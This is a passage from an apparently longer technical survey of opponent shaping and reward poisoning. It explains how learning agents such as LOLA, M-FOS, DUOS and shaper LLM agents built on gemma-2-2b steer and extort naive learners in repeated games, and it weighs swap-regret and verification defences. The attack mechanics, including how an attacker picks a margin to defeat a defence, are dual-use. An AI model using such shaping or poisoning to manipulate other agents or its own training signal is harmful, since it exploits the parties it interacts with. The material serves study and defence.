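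Suppose the shaper plays tit-for-tat for 20 rounds, with the payoffs from the first section. A learner that always cooperates earns 20 × 3 = 60, while one that always defects earns 5 + 19 × 1 = 24. If the shaper always defects, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns 20. Each of the learner's policies does better against one of the shaper's, so neither dominates the other. The dominance argument still applies, but to whole policies instead of single moves.

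A learner can therefore be right to cooperate and still have high regret. A learner that always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 60 over 20 rounds. Defecting throughout would have earned 100 if tit-for-tat's moves had stayed fixed, so the learner's regret is 40, or 2 per round. But tit-for-tat would have answered defection with defection, so the learner would have earned only 24.

### Looking one learning step ahead

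The first well-known shaping method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A naive agent adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its expected return *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the other agent's policy θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next. This step depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can change its own policy to alter what the opponent learns. If each policy is a single number, the calculation adds a push on θ₁ in proportion to

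(∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor is how much the shaper gains if θ₂ rises. The second is how much a rise in θ₁ increases the opponent's incentive to raise θ₂.

In one round of matching pennies, let *p* be the shaper's probability of showing heads. The first factor is 2(2*p* − 1) and the second is −4, so the push is proportional to −8(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is above ½ and positive when it is below, so it moves the shaper towards the even mixture. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents settled at this equilibrium in repeated matching pennies.

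In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation pushes the shaper towards defection. If *p* is the shaper's probability of cooperating, the first factor is 4 − *p*, which is positive because the shaper gains when the learner cooperates. The second is −1, which is negative because the learner gains more from defecting when the shaper is more cooperative. With memory, the shaper can do better by cooperating more often specifically after the learner has cooperated, which rewards the learner for cooperating.

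Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The naive pairs ended in mutual defection and averaged about −2. The LOLA pairs learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperated. LOLA agents also earned the highest average return in a tournament against other learning methods.

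The original LOLA calculation requires the opponent's policy and payoffs, although *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that a LOLA agent can estimate the policy from observed moves. The calculation also looks only one step ahead. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped.

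### Treating the learner's training as one long game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed the need for these derivatives in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their method, M-FOS, treats the learner's whole course of training as one larger game, in which each step is an episode of the original game. The shaper chooses a policy for the episode, receives the episode's total reward, and sees both agents' policies before choosing again. It aims to maximise its total reward over 100 episodes, so it can accept an early loss if the learner's resulting behaviour earns it more later. Standard reinforcement learning can find such a strategy without a formula for how the learner updates.

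In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered extortion, a strategy that Press and Dyson had described mathematically in 2012. An extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but takes most of the benefit. With the payoffs from the first section, for example, it can choose its moves as follows:

| Previous round | Extortioner's probability of cooperating |
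|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

If the learner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds in the long run. The learner averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 per round and the extortioner averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 ≈ 3.73. If the learner always defects, both average 1 in the long run. The learner therefore earns more by cooperating, although the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the learner's.

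On the scale where mutual defection gives each player −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2, than by learning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how M-FOS first gets the learner to cooperate consistently, then switches between extortion and outright defection. This resembles the optimizer's schedule against mean-based learners in the three-action game, where the optimizer also gained because the learner responded too late.

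M-FOS agents cooperated when Lu and colleagues trained them against each other. The researchers started with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes M-FOS agents as commonly exploiting naive learners but reciprocating when they train with each other.

M-FOS uses one component to play the game and another to shape the learner, which makes it hard to use in larger games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified this into a method called Shaper, which uses a single neural network for both. The network keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can react both to the last move and to how the learner has changed over time.

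### Language models as shapers and learners

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted these methods to language models. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, as the players and trained both further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, a player read a description of the game and answered with a single letter.

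The naive learner saw the previous round's moves and updated after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper saw how often each outcome had occurred so far, including in earlier games, and updated only after five games. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for changing what the learner did in later games, although the shaper never saw the learner's parameters.

The prisoner's dilemma was the usual one, except that defecting against a cooperator paid 4 instead of 5. In chicken, two drivers who both swerved got 2 each, a driver who went straight while the other swerved got 3 to the other's 1, and a crash cost each of them 5. After training, each pair played 100 games:

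| Average payoff per round | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to nothing. The learner ended up earning much less than the 1 it could have secured by defecting. This may be because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely finds out what defection would earn. In a version where both agents began by cooperating 99% of the time, some pairs did not change their behaviour until the researchers added an incentive to explore.

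Compared with a game between two naive learners, the shaper gained 2.96 per round and the learner lost 0.90, so about 30% of the shaper's gain came at the learner's expense. In matching pennies, the entire gain came at the learner's expense.

The matching pennies result is consistent with the limit on what an optimizer can win in a zero-sum game, because that limit depends on the learner's regret. The winning outcomes, two heads and two tails, occurred equally often, so the learner could have averaged about 0 by always showing the same side. Instead it lost 0.99 per round, which means its regret per round was also about 0.99. A no-regret learner would not keep losing at that rate. Garcia Segura and colleagues also cut the naive learners' learning rate in this game to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate they settled on predictable strategies.

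In chicken, the shaper began going straight early in training, so the learner made no mistake by swerving, which is the best reply. Each pair of naive learners also ended with one driver going straight and the other swerving, but which one swerved varied between runs. The shaper consistently got the outcome it preferred, much as a leader does by committing to a strategy.

To check whether the shaper succeeded because it had extra information, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current game. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, letters stood for the actions, and the model's initial bias toward certain letters determined which learner swerved. The better-informed learner earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but when the researchers changed the letters for the opponent's actions, it earned 1.00 to the opponent's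 3.00.

The shapers also succeeded when learners started out either more or less inclined to cooperate. The prompt's wording mattered somewhat more. When it presented the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table, the shaper's payoff fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53.

### When shaping helps the learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed one payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, giving the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation and leaving the learner's payoffs the same. Every pair learned to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 per round, compared with 0.10 against the exploitative shaper. The shaper used the same technique in both cases, so the learner earned more because the shaper's incentives had changed.

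However, a shaper that values the learner's payoff will not necessarily get the learner to cooperate. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. It would then get 4 by cooperating with a defector and only 2 by defecting too, so it would have no reason to punish defection. In that game's equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. In the version with a reward of 6, the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector, so the learner has to cooperate to get the shaper's cooperation.

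In the stag hunt, two hunters who both choose stag get 4 each, and two who both choose hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose hare gets 3 and the one who chose stag gets 0. Hunting stag together is best for both, but choosing stag is risky, and 90% of naive pairs settled on hare, with an average payoff of 1.30 across all runs. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stag and earned about 3.96, even though nobody changed the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a shaper can't raise its own payoff without lowering the learner's.

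Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the learning rule. An action's advantage is how much more it is expected to earn an agent than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. An ordinary learner favours actions with a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment adds the other player's advantage, multiplied by a running total of the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting for more. With other constants set to 1, suppose an action's advantage is −1 for the agent and 3 for the other player. If the running total is 2, the action scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and the agent learns to take it more often. If the total is −2, the action scores −7 and the agent learns to take it less often. The agent therefore learns to help the other player when things have gone well for it and to hurt the other player when they have gone badly.

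*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each company can spend money to reduce climate risks that affect them all. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including some PPO agents whose investors were rewarded for supporting climate-friendly companies. The Advantage Alignment agents also spent less on mitigation to reach the same level of risk.

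This test was stylised, because Duque and colleagues made each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective as in the simulator's original settings to create a conflict between individual and shared interests. Under the original settings, there was little such conflict to resolve, because paying investors to care about the climate made almost no difference to the outcome.

### Discovering a learning rule

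The methods so far either follow a hand-written learning rule or train a network to play one particular game. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as the learning rule itself, a method they call DUOS. After each 20-round match, the network uses the record of play to change the agent's policy for the next match. They trained it to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches. Its opponent was a copy of itself 40% of the time, a naive learner 40% of the time, and otherwise an agent that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents designed to exploit the rule.

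After training, DUOS has access only to the moves in the last match and its own rewards, policy and payoff table. It has no access to its opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. In the same tournament, M-FOS received the opponent's exact policy after every match, and a version of LOLA had both players' payoffs and assumed that the opponent was naive.

Each pairing in the payoff-table games lasted 50 matches, and Lee and colleagues averaged the results over at least 128 repetitions. They also used Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and gain 1 for each coin they collect, but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. These are the average rewards of the four methods that played all five games, including their results against other entrants:

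| Game | DUOS | Shaper | M-FOS | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2.18 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.64 |
| **Matching pennies** | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| **Chicken** | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| **Stag hunt** | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 3.34 |
| **Coin Game** | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| **Overall (0 = worst entrant, 1 = best)** | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

DUOS had the best overall score but came first only in the prisoner's dilemma. It played chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, which probably lowered its reward. In Coin Game, its rule turned into an ordinary learning rule that didn't shape opponents.

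Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned an average of 3.96 per round and the learner earned 0.90. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. To find out why, Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's final policy and had the same learner train against it from the start. The learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore succeeded by changing its policy as the learner changed, and a memory-based threat in its final policy would not have been enough. When DUOS played against a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

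The naive learner did far better against LOLA, averaging 2.60 per round to LOLA's 2.90. Both averages are much higher than either agent would get from mutual defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings yet had the highest average score. This is possible because the two players' total payoff varies. For example, a player that beats its opponent by 2.10 to 1.30 scores less than one that draws 3 to 3. In matching pennies, a player's margin over its opponent is always twice its own score, so the method with the highest average score also has the highest average margin.

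Exploitation can backfire, as it did in the game of Chicken, where two drivers who swerved got 3 each and a crash scored 0. M-FOS and Shaper, both trained against naive learners, had learned to drive straight on, and they scored about 3.9 against the naive learner, which swerved. But they usually crashed when they met each other, averaging 0.06 and 0.26, and the naive learner finished ahead of both.

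The comparison depends on how well Lee and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, their version of M-FOS matched its published results, but their version of Shaper fell slightly short of its target. They couldn't reproduce Advantage Alignment's published result for that game in any of six attempts, partly because its authors hadn't released code for the experiment, so they left it out.

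### Small games and familiar opponents

Most of these shapers practiced extensively against the kind of learner they later exploited. For the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on about 4.2 million simulated courses of learning, each starting with a new opponent. Someone trying to manipulate a deployed system might get only one attempt. In the tournament, DUOS faced naive learners that learned faster than those in its training but used the same kind of learning rule. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, and tested it with the learner it had trained alongside.

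In the payoff-table games, Lee and colleagues also gave the naive learners more information than usual by showing them the shaper's exact policy after each match, but the learners still didn't anticipate that the policy would change. Neither team tested a learner designed to have low regret or low swap regret, so their results don't show how much a shaper could extract from the learners in the earlier theory.

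The language-model experiments used a single small model, two players and two actions per game. Larger models might be better at shaping, harder to shape, or both. The players communicated only through their moves. Agents that could talk might make promises or threats before acting, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether this would strengthen or weaken a shaper's influence.

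## Which defences work against poisoned rewards, and which against strategic opponents?

Low swap regret limits what an optimizer can gain from a learner, but it doesn't help against an attacker who falsifies the learner's rewards. To resist false rewards, a learner needs either some true rewards to compare them with or correct assumptions about how the attacker works.

### Why low regret doesn't protect against false rewards

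A learner calculates its regret from the rewards it sees. In the earlier bandit example, three arms had average rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker lowered the first to 0.4 to make the second look best. A learner that picks the second arm in all 10,000 rounds has no regret on the false rewards, but it earns 3,000 less than it would have from the first arm. Picking arms at random would have earned it the same amount on average, since the mean of the three true averages is also 0.5.

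The game redesign of Ma and colleagues relies on players having low regret. The lower a player's regret on the false payoffs, the more often it follows the target. Low swap regret doesn't protect against this attack either, because every no-swap-regret learner is also a no-regret learner. When the false game is a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average play converges to the target, which appears to them to be a Nash equilibrium.

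Defences against false rewards don't protect a learner from an optimizer either. In the three-action game, the optimizer exploited a mean-based learner without changing any rewards, so a learner that checked every reward would have found no false ones.

### How low swap regret limits an optimizer

In a zero-sum game, ordinary low regret already keeps an optimizer close to the value of the game. In a general-sum game, Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret keeps it close to its Stackelberg value, *V*. Their proof has three steps:

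1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action *b*, the shares of those rounds in which the optimizer played each of its own actions form a mixed strategy, α.
2. If *b* is a best response to α, the optimizer averaged at most *V* in those rounds, because it could have committed to α and received the same response.
3. If *b* isn't a best response to α, the learner would have gained at least some amount δ per round by replacing *b* with the best response. A learner with swap regret *S* can therefore have played such actions in at most *S*/δ rounds.

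The third step works only if δ doesn't shrink as the game gets longer, and an optimizer could make it shrink by keeping the learner close to a tie. Hartline gives a second proof that covers this case. If *b* is within *r* of a best response, the most the optimizer can earn is the solution to a linear program, and it is at most *V* + *Cr*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the game. Averaging over all the learner's actions gives a bound on the optimizer's payoff per round of *V* plus *C* times the learner's swap regret per round.

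In the three-action game, *V* is 0 and *C* is 2. If the optimizer plays Bottom with probability (1 + *r*)/2, Right is worse than Mid by *r*, and the optimizer earns 2*r* when the learner plays Right.

Blum and Mansour found a standard way to turn a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy recommends a mixture of actions. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A's copy recommends playing A 80% of the time, and B's copy recommends playing A 40% of the time. The learner plays A with probability 2/3, because choosing A's copy with probability 2/3 and B's with probability 1/3, then playing the chosen copy's mixture, gives the same probability: 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. As feedback, A's copy receives each round's payoffs multiplied by 2/3, and B's copy receives them multiplied by 1/3. Each copy learns which action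 would have been the best replacement for its own.

According to Hartline, this is why the optimizer's schedule in the three-action game fails against such a learner. When the learner switches from Left to Right, it starts collecting fresh evidence about Right and soon finds that Mid is better, whereas a mean-based learner would still rely on hundreds of old rounds of Top. Over a million rounds, Hartline's bound on swap regret in this game is about 0.013 per round, so the optimizer can earn at most about 0.025 per round, compared with the roughly 0.85 it earned against exponential weights.

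Learners with only two actions get this protection from ordinary low regret. Deng and colleagues point out that there are three ways to replace the actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. Ordinary regret covers the first two. The gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of the other two gains, because always playing the first action changes only the rounds in which the learner played the second, and vice versa. So if neither fixed action would have gained more than *R*, exchanging them would have gained at most 2*R*. This result doesn't cover the naive learners in the previous section, which had two moves but many policies.

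### When the protection is slow

In some games, the learner's swap regret has to become extremely small before it limits the optimizer much. Hartline gives this example, in which ε is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But playing Left against Up costs the learner only ε and gives the optimizer 1, so *C* is 1/ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the learner uses exponential weights with a learning rate suited to payoffs between 0 and 1. An optimizer that always plays Up then gets:

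| Rounds | Optimizer's average payoff | Learner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 1 million | 0.083 | 0.0008 |
| 100 million | 0.0083 | 0.00008 |

If the learner had known that none of its payoffs could exceed 0.01, it could have learned about 100 times faster and played Left only about 84 times in 10,000 rounds. The protection is slow here because the learner's choice matters much more to the optimizer than to the learner, whereas in a zero-sum game it always matters equally to both.

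### What the optimizer keeps

Even a learner with no swap regret can't stop the optimizer from earning its Stackelberg value. In the earlier game with Up and Down, this leaves the learner with about 0.5 per round instead of the 1 it would get without commitment. It can't recover the difference, because it is already playing its best response to the optimizer's mixture.

Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability mainly because it makes the game simpler for the learner. In their example, sellers use pricing algorithms on an online marketplace. The marketplace's owner has more data than the sellers, who may not know how it makes its profit. If the owner gains nothing by varying its strategy over time, the sellers don't have to predict what it will do next.

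### Private information and sequences of moves

Hartline notes that Bayesian and sequential games both require stronger conditions than low swap regret. In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as how much a buyer values the item on sale. In a sequential game, players choose plans that cover several moves.

The proof by Deng and colleagues still works if every complete plan counts as one action, but there may be too many plans to test. A learner with two possible replies to each of ten signals has 1,024 plans. It could instead measure its swap regret separately for each signal, but an optimizer may be able to exploit a learner that does this.

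Suppose the learner sees a red or blue signal with equal probability, and the optimizer shows heads or tails without seeing the signal. The learner can bet on heads, which pays 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, or play safe, which pays 0.4 after red and 0.6 after blue. The optimizer gets 1 if the learner plays safe after red or bets after blue, and 0 otherwise. Against a fixed mixture, the learner plays safe after red only if the chance of heads is at most 40%, and bets after blue only if it is at least 60%. The optimizer can't achieve both, so its Stackelberg value is 0.5. Now suppose play goes as follows:

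| Part of the game | Optimizer | After red | After blue | Optimizer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First third** | Tails | Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| **Second third** | Even mixture | Safe | Bet | 1 |
| **Last third** | Heads | Bet | Bet | 0.5 |

The optimizer averages 0.67. After red, the learner plays safe in the first two-thirds of the game, when the optimizer shows heads 25% of the time. After blue, it bets in the last two-thirds, when the optimizer shows heads 75% of the time. The learner therefore has no swap regret after either signal. Its mistake appears only when both replies are tested together. In the second third, it would have earned 0.1 more per round by reversing both replies. A particular learning algorithm might not play this way, but testing each signal separately doesn't rule it out.

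*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses a stricter test called profile swap regret. It is zero only if the long-run average of play is a mixture of outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a fixed strategy. Each of these outcomes gives the optimizer at most its Stackelberg value, so their average does too. Collina and colleagues report that keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability in these games. Efficient algorithms can do this, though profile swap regret is hard to calculate for a given record of play.

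### When several protected learners play together

Collina and colleagues show that an optimizer can still manipulate two learners that each have low swap regret. In their example, each player shows heads or tails. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners' choices differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights.

If the optimizer alternates between heads and tails, the learners' records stay balanced. Each learner shows heads about half the time, so the two show different sides in about half the rounds. If the optimizer tosses a coin instead, one side gets ahead by chance and both learners become more likely to show it. When each shows heads with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. The optimizer therefore earns more by alternating than by playing any fixed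 mixture.

Alternation gives the optimizer only a small advantage over a fair coin. By an approximate calculation, the optimizer earns 0.486 per round with a fair coin and almost 0.5 with alternation, and the proof guarantees a difference of only about 0.00001. The optimizer also doesn't beat its most favourable Stackelberg value. If it plays an even mixture, the learners earn ½ whatever they do, so they could always show different sides, which would give the optimizer 1.

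Collina and colleagues propose a procedure that all the learners follow together. It steers play toward outcomes in which the learners are in equilibrium with one another against a fixed mixture of the optimizer's actions, or toward averages of such outcomes. The learners track how far play is from this target set. In each round, they imagine an opponent that tries to increase that distance, compute a Nash equilibrium of the game with that opponent, and play their parts in it. The imagined opponent is already doing as much as it can, so the real optimizer can't push play any further in the same direction. After *T* rounds, play is within √(2/*T*) of the target set, or about 0.0014 after a million rounds.

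The learners must know one another's payoffs and follow the same procedure, which competing sellers may be unwilling or unable to do. They don't need to know the optimizer's payoffs or share random numbers. If one learner stops following the procedure, the others may notice that their payoffs differ from what they expected and switch to ordinary no-swap-regret learning, which still protects them individually but not jointly. To detect the change, they have to choose actions at random in a fraction *T*^(−1/4) of the *T* rounds, or about 3% when *T* is a million.

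The remedy removes the reward for changing strategy but doesn't necessarily reduce the optimizer's payoff. Under the final version of the remedy, the optimizer can bring about every outcome in the target set. In the heads-or-tails example, that set includes the outcome in which the learners always differ, so the optimizer can earn 1 instead of ½, while the learners still earn ½ each.

Computing a Nash equilibrium every round may also take too long. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can protect learners in every game unless approximate equilibria can also be found efficiently, which complexity theorists think unlikely. They start with any two-player game and add an optimizer that can earn as much as either learner would gain by changing its action. If the learners keep this optimizer's average payoff close to zero, they must have come close to an equilibrium of the original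 game in some round, so efficient learning algorithms that did this would also find approximate equilibria efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and researchers have found efficient protections for repeated single-item auctions.

### Working backwards from the attack

A learner given false rewards may be able to work out which ones an attacker changed. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and how the environment works. They also assume that it makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. If an alternative trails the target by exactly that margin, the attacker may therefore have changed rewards to create the gap, whereas it had no need to act against an alternative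 that trails by more.

In the bandit example, this attacker would lower the first arm by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, because two changes of 0.2 have a smaller sum of squares than one change of 0.4:

| | First arm | Second arm (target) | Third arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True rewards** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **False rewards** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A learner that knows the margin is 0.1 sees that the first arm trails by exactly that amount. The attacker could have lowered the first arm's average and raised the second's by any amount *a*, so the true averages are 0.6 + *a* and 0.7 − *a*. If the learner picks the second arm more often than the first, a large *a* would make its true reward very low. If it picks the two arms equally often, *a* cancels out and it averages 0.65, the most it can guarantee. An undefended learner would pick only the second arm and get 0.5. The best possible average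 is 0.8, so the defence cuts the loss from 0.3 to 0.15.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy always does at least as well on the true rewards as on the false ones, so the learner can calculate a guaranteed minimum for its true score. They also bound the defended policy's loss relative to that of the attacker's target policy, but this guarantee weakens as actions have more effect on later states. In a test with four states, the defence raised the learner's true score from −0.42 to 0.03; the best possible score was 0.34.

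If the learner doesn't know the margin, it has to assume an upper limit. With a limit of 0.05, the gap of 0.1 in the example would look genuine and the learner would adopt the attacker's target. With a limit of 0.2, it would recognise the attack, but if the rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 were genuine, it would still split its choices and lose 0.05 per round. An attacker that knows the limit can defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, though it then has to change the rewards more. Random errors in the rewards also weakened the defence in experiments, because the rewards for the alternatives were no longer lower by exactly the margin.

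### Checking some of the rewards

A learner that can check rewards against a trusted source doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a bandit learner that can pay to see the true reward in any round it chooses, for example through an audit or a secure connection. The attacker sees each choice and reward and can change unverified rewards by an unlimited total amount.

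In their simplest method, the learner verifies rewards from every arm until it can tell which is best, then keeps picking that arm and ignores further rewards. In the example, the best two arms differ by 0.3. With about 320 verified rewards from an arm, the chance that its average is wrong by 0.15 or more is about one in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. The learner therefore needs fewer than 1,000 checks for three arms. For a game 100 times as long, it needs about a third more checks to reduce the chance of error to one in 100 million.

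In general, the number of checks grows in proportion to log *T*. Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can recover its usual performance against every attack if its number of checks grows more slowly than this. If two arms are almost equally good, the simple method might still be checking when the game ends, so the researchers also give a version that keeps choosing between arms while it checks.

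A strict limit on checks makes defence harder. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, the learner can't fully recover from an attacker with unlimited tampering. They also give a method for a weaker attacker, which must choose its changes before seeing which arm the learner picks. With total tampering *C* and *B* checks, the learner's regret is then at most on the order of the smaller of *C* and *T*/√*B*, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, *T*/√*B* is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Whether a similar method works against stronger attackers is an open question.

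Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe other recent defences as robust training and detection schemes. Robust learners that have no trusted source generally assume a limit on the attacker's tampering, which can be restrictive. For example, the algorithm mentioned earlier has true regret of about √*T* + *C*², where *C* is the total tampering. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, total tampering of 100 gives a bound of 11,000, or about 0.011 per round. But the attacks described earlier may need total tampering of about √*T*, which is 1,000. The bound is then about a million, or 1 per round, which gives no protection.

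A system's owner can also use Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test to look for weaknesses before an attack. The researchers extend it from one target policy to a set of similar ones, but the extended test works only if all the policies in the set lead to the same states. Otherwise the owner has to test each policy separately.

All these defences against poisoning assume that an action's true average reward doesn't depend on a changing opponent. In a game, a player who checks the rewards and then commits to an action could lose badly. In matching pennies, for example, the row player could show tails while the column player was checking, so that heads looked best. The column player would then commit to heads, and the row player could show heads and win every round after that.

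A learner facing both threats could instead check randomly chosen rounds throughout the game and learn only from those. Hartline uses a similar method for learners that see only some of their payoffs. Suppose each check reveals every action's true reward, and neither the attacker nor the optimizer can predict which rounds the learner will check. With *m* checks on average and *k* actions, his regret bound for exponential weights then becomes 2*h*√(ln *k* / *m*) per round, measured on the true rewards. For matching pennies, where *h* = 2, 10,000 checks would limit the learner's regret to about 0.033 per round, however long the game lasted. The learner could also use these checks in Blum and Mansour's method to keep its swap regret low.
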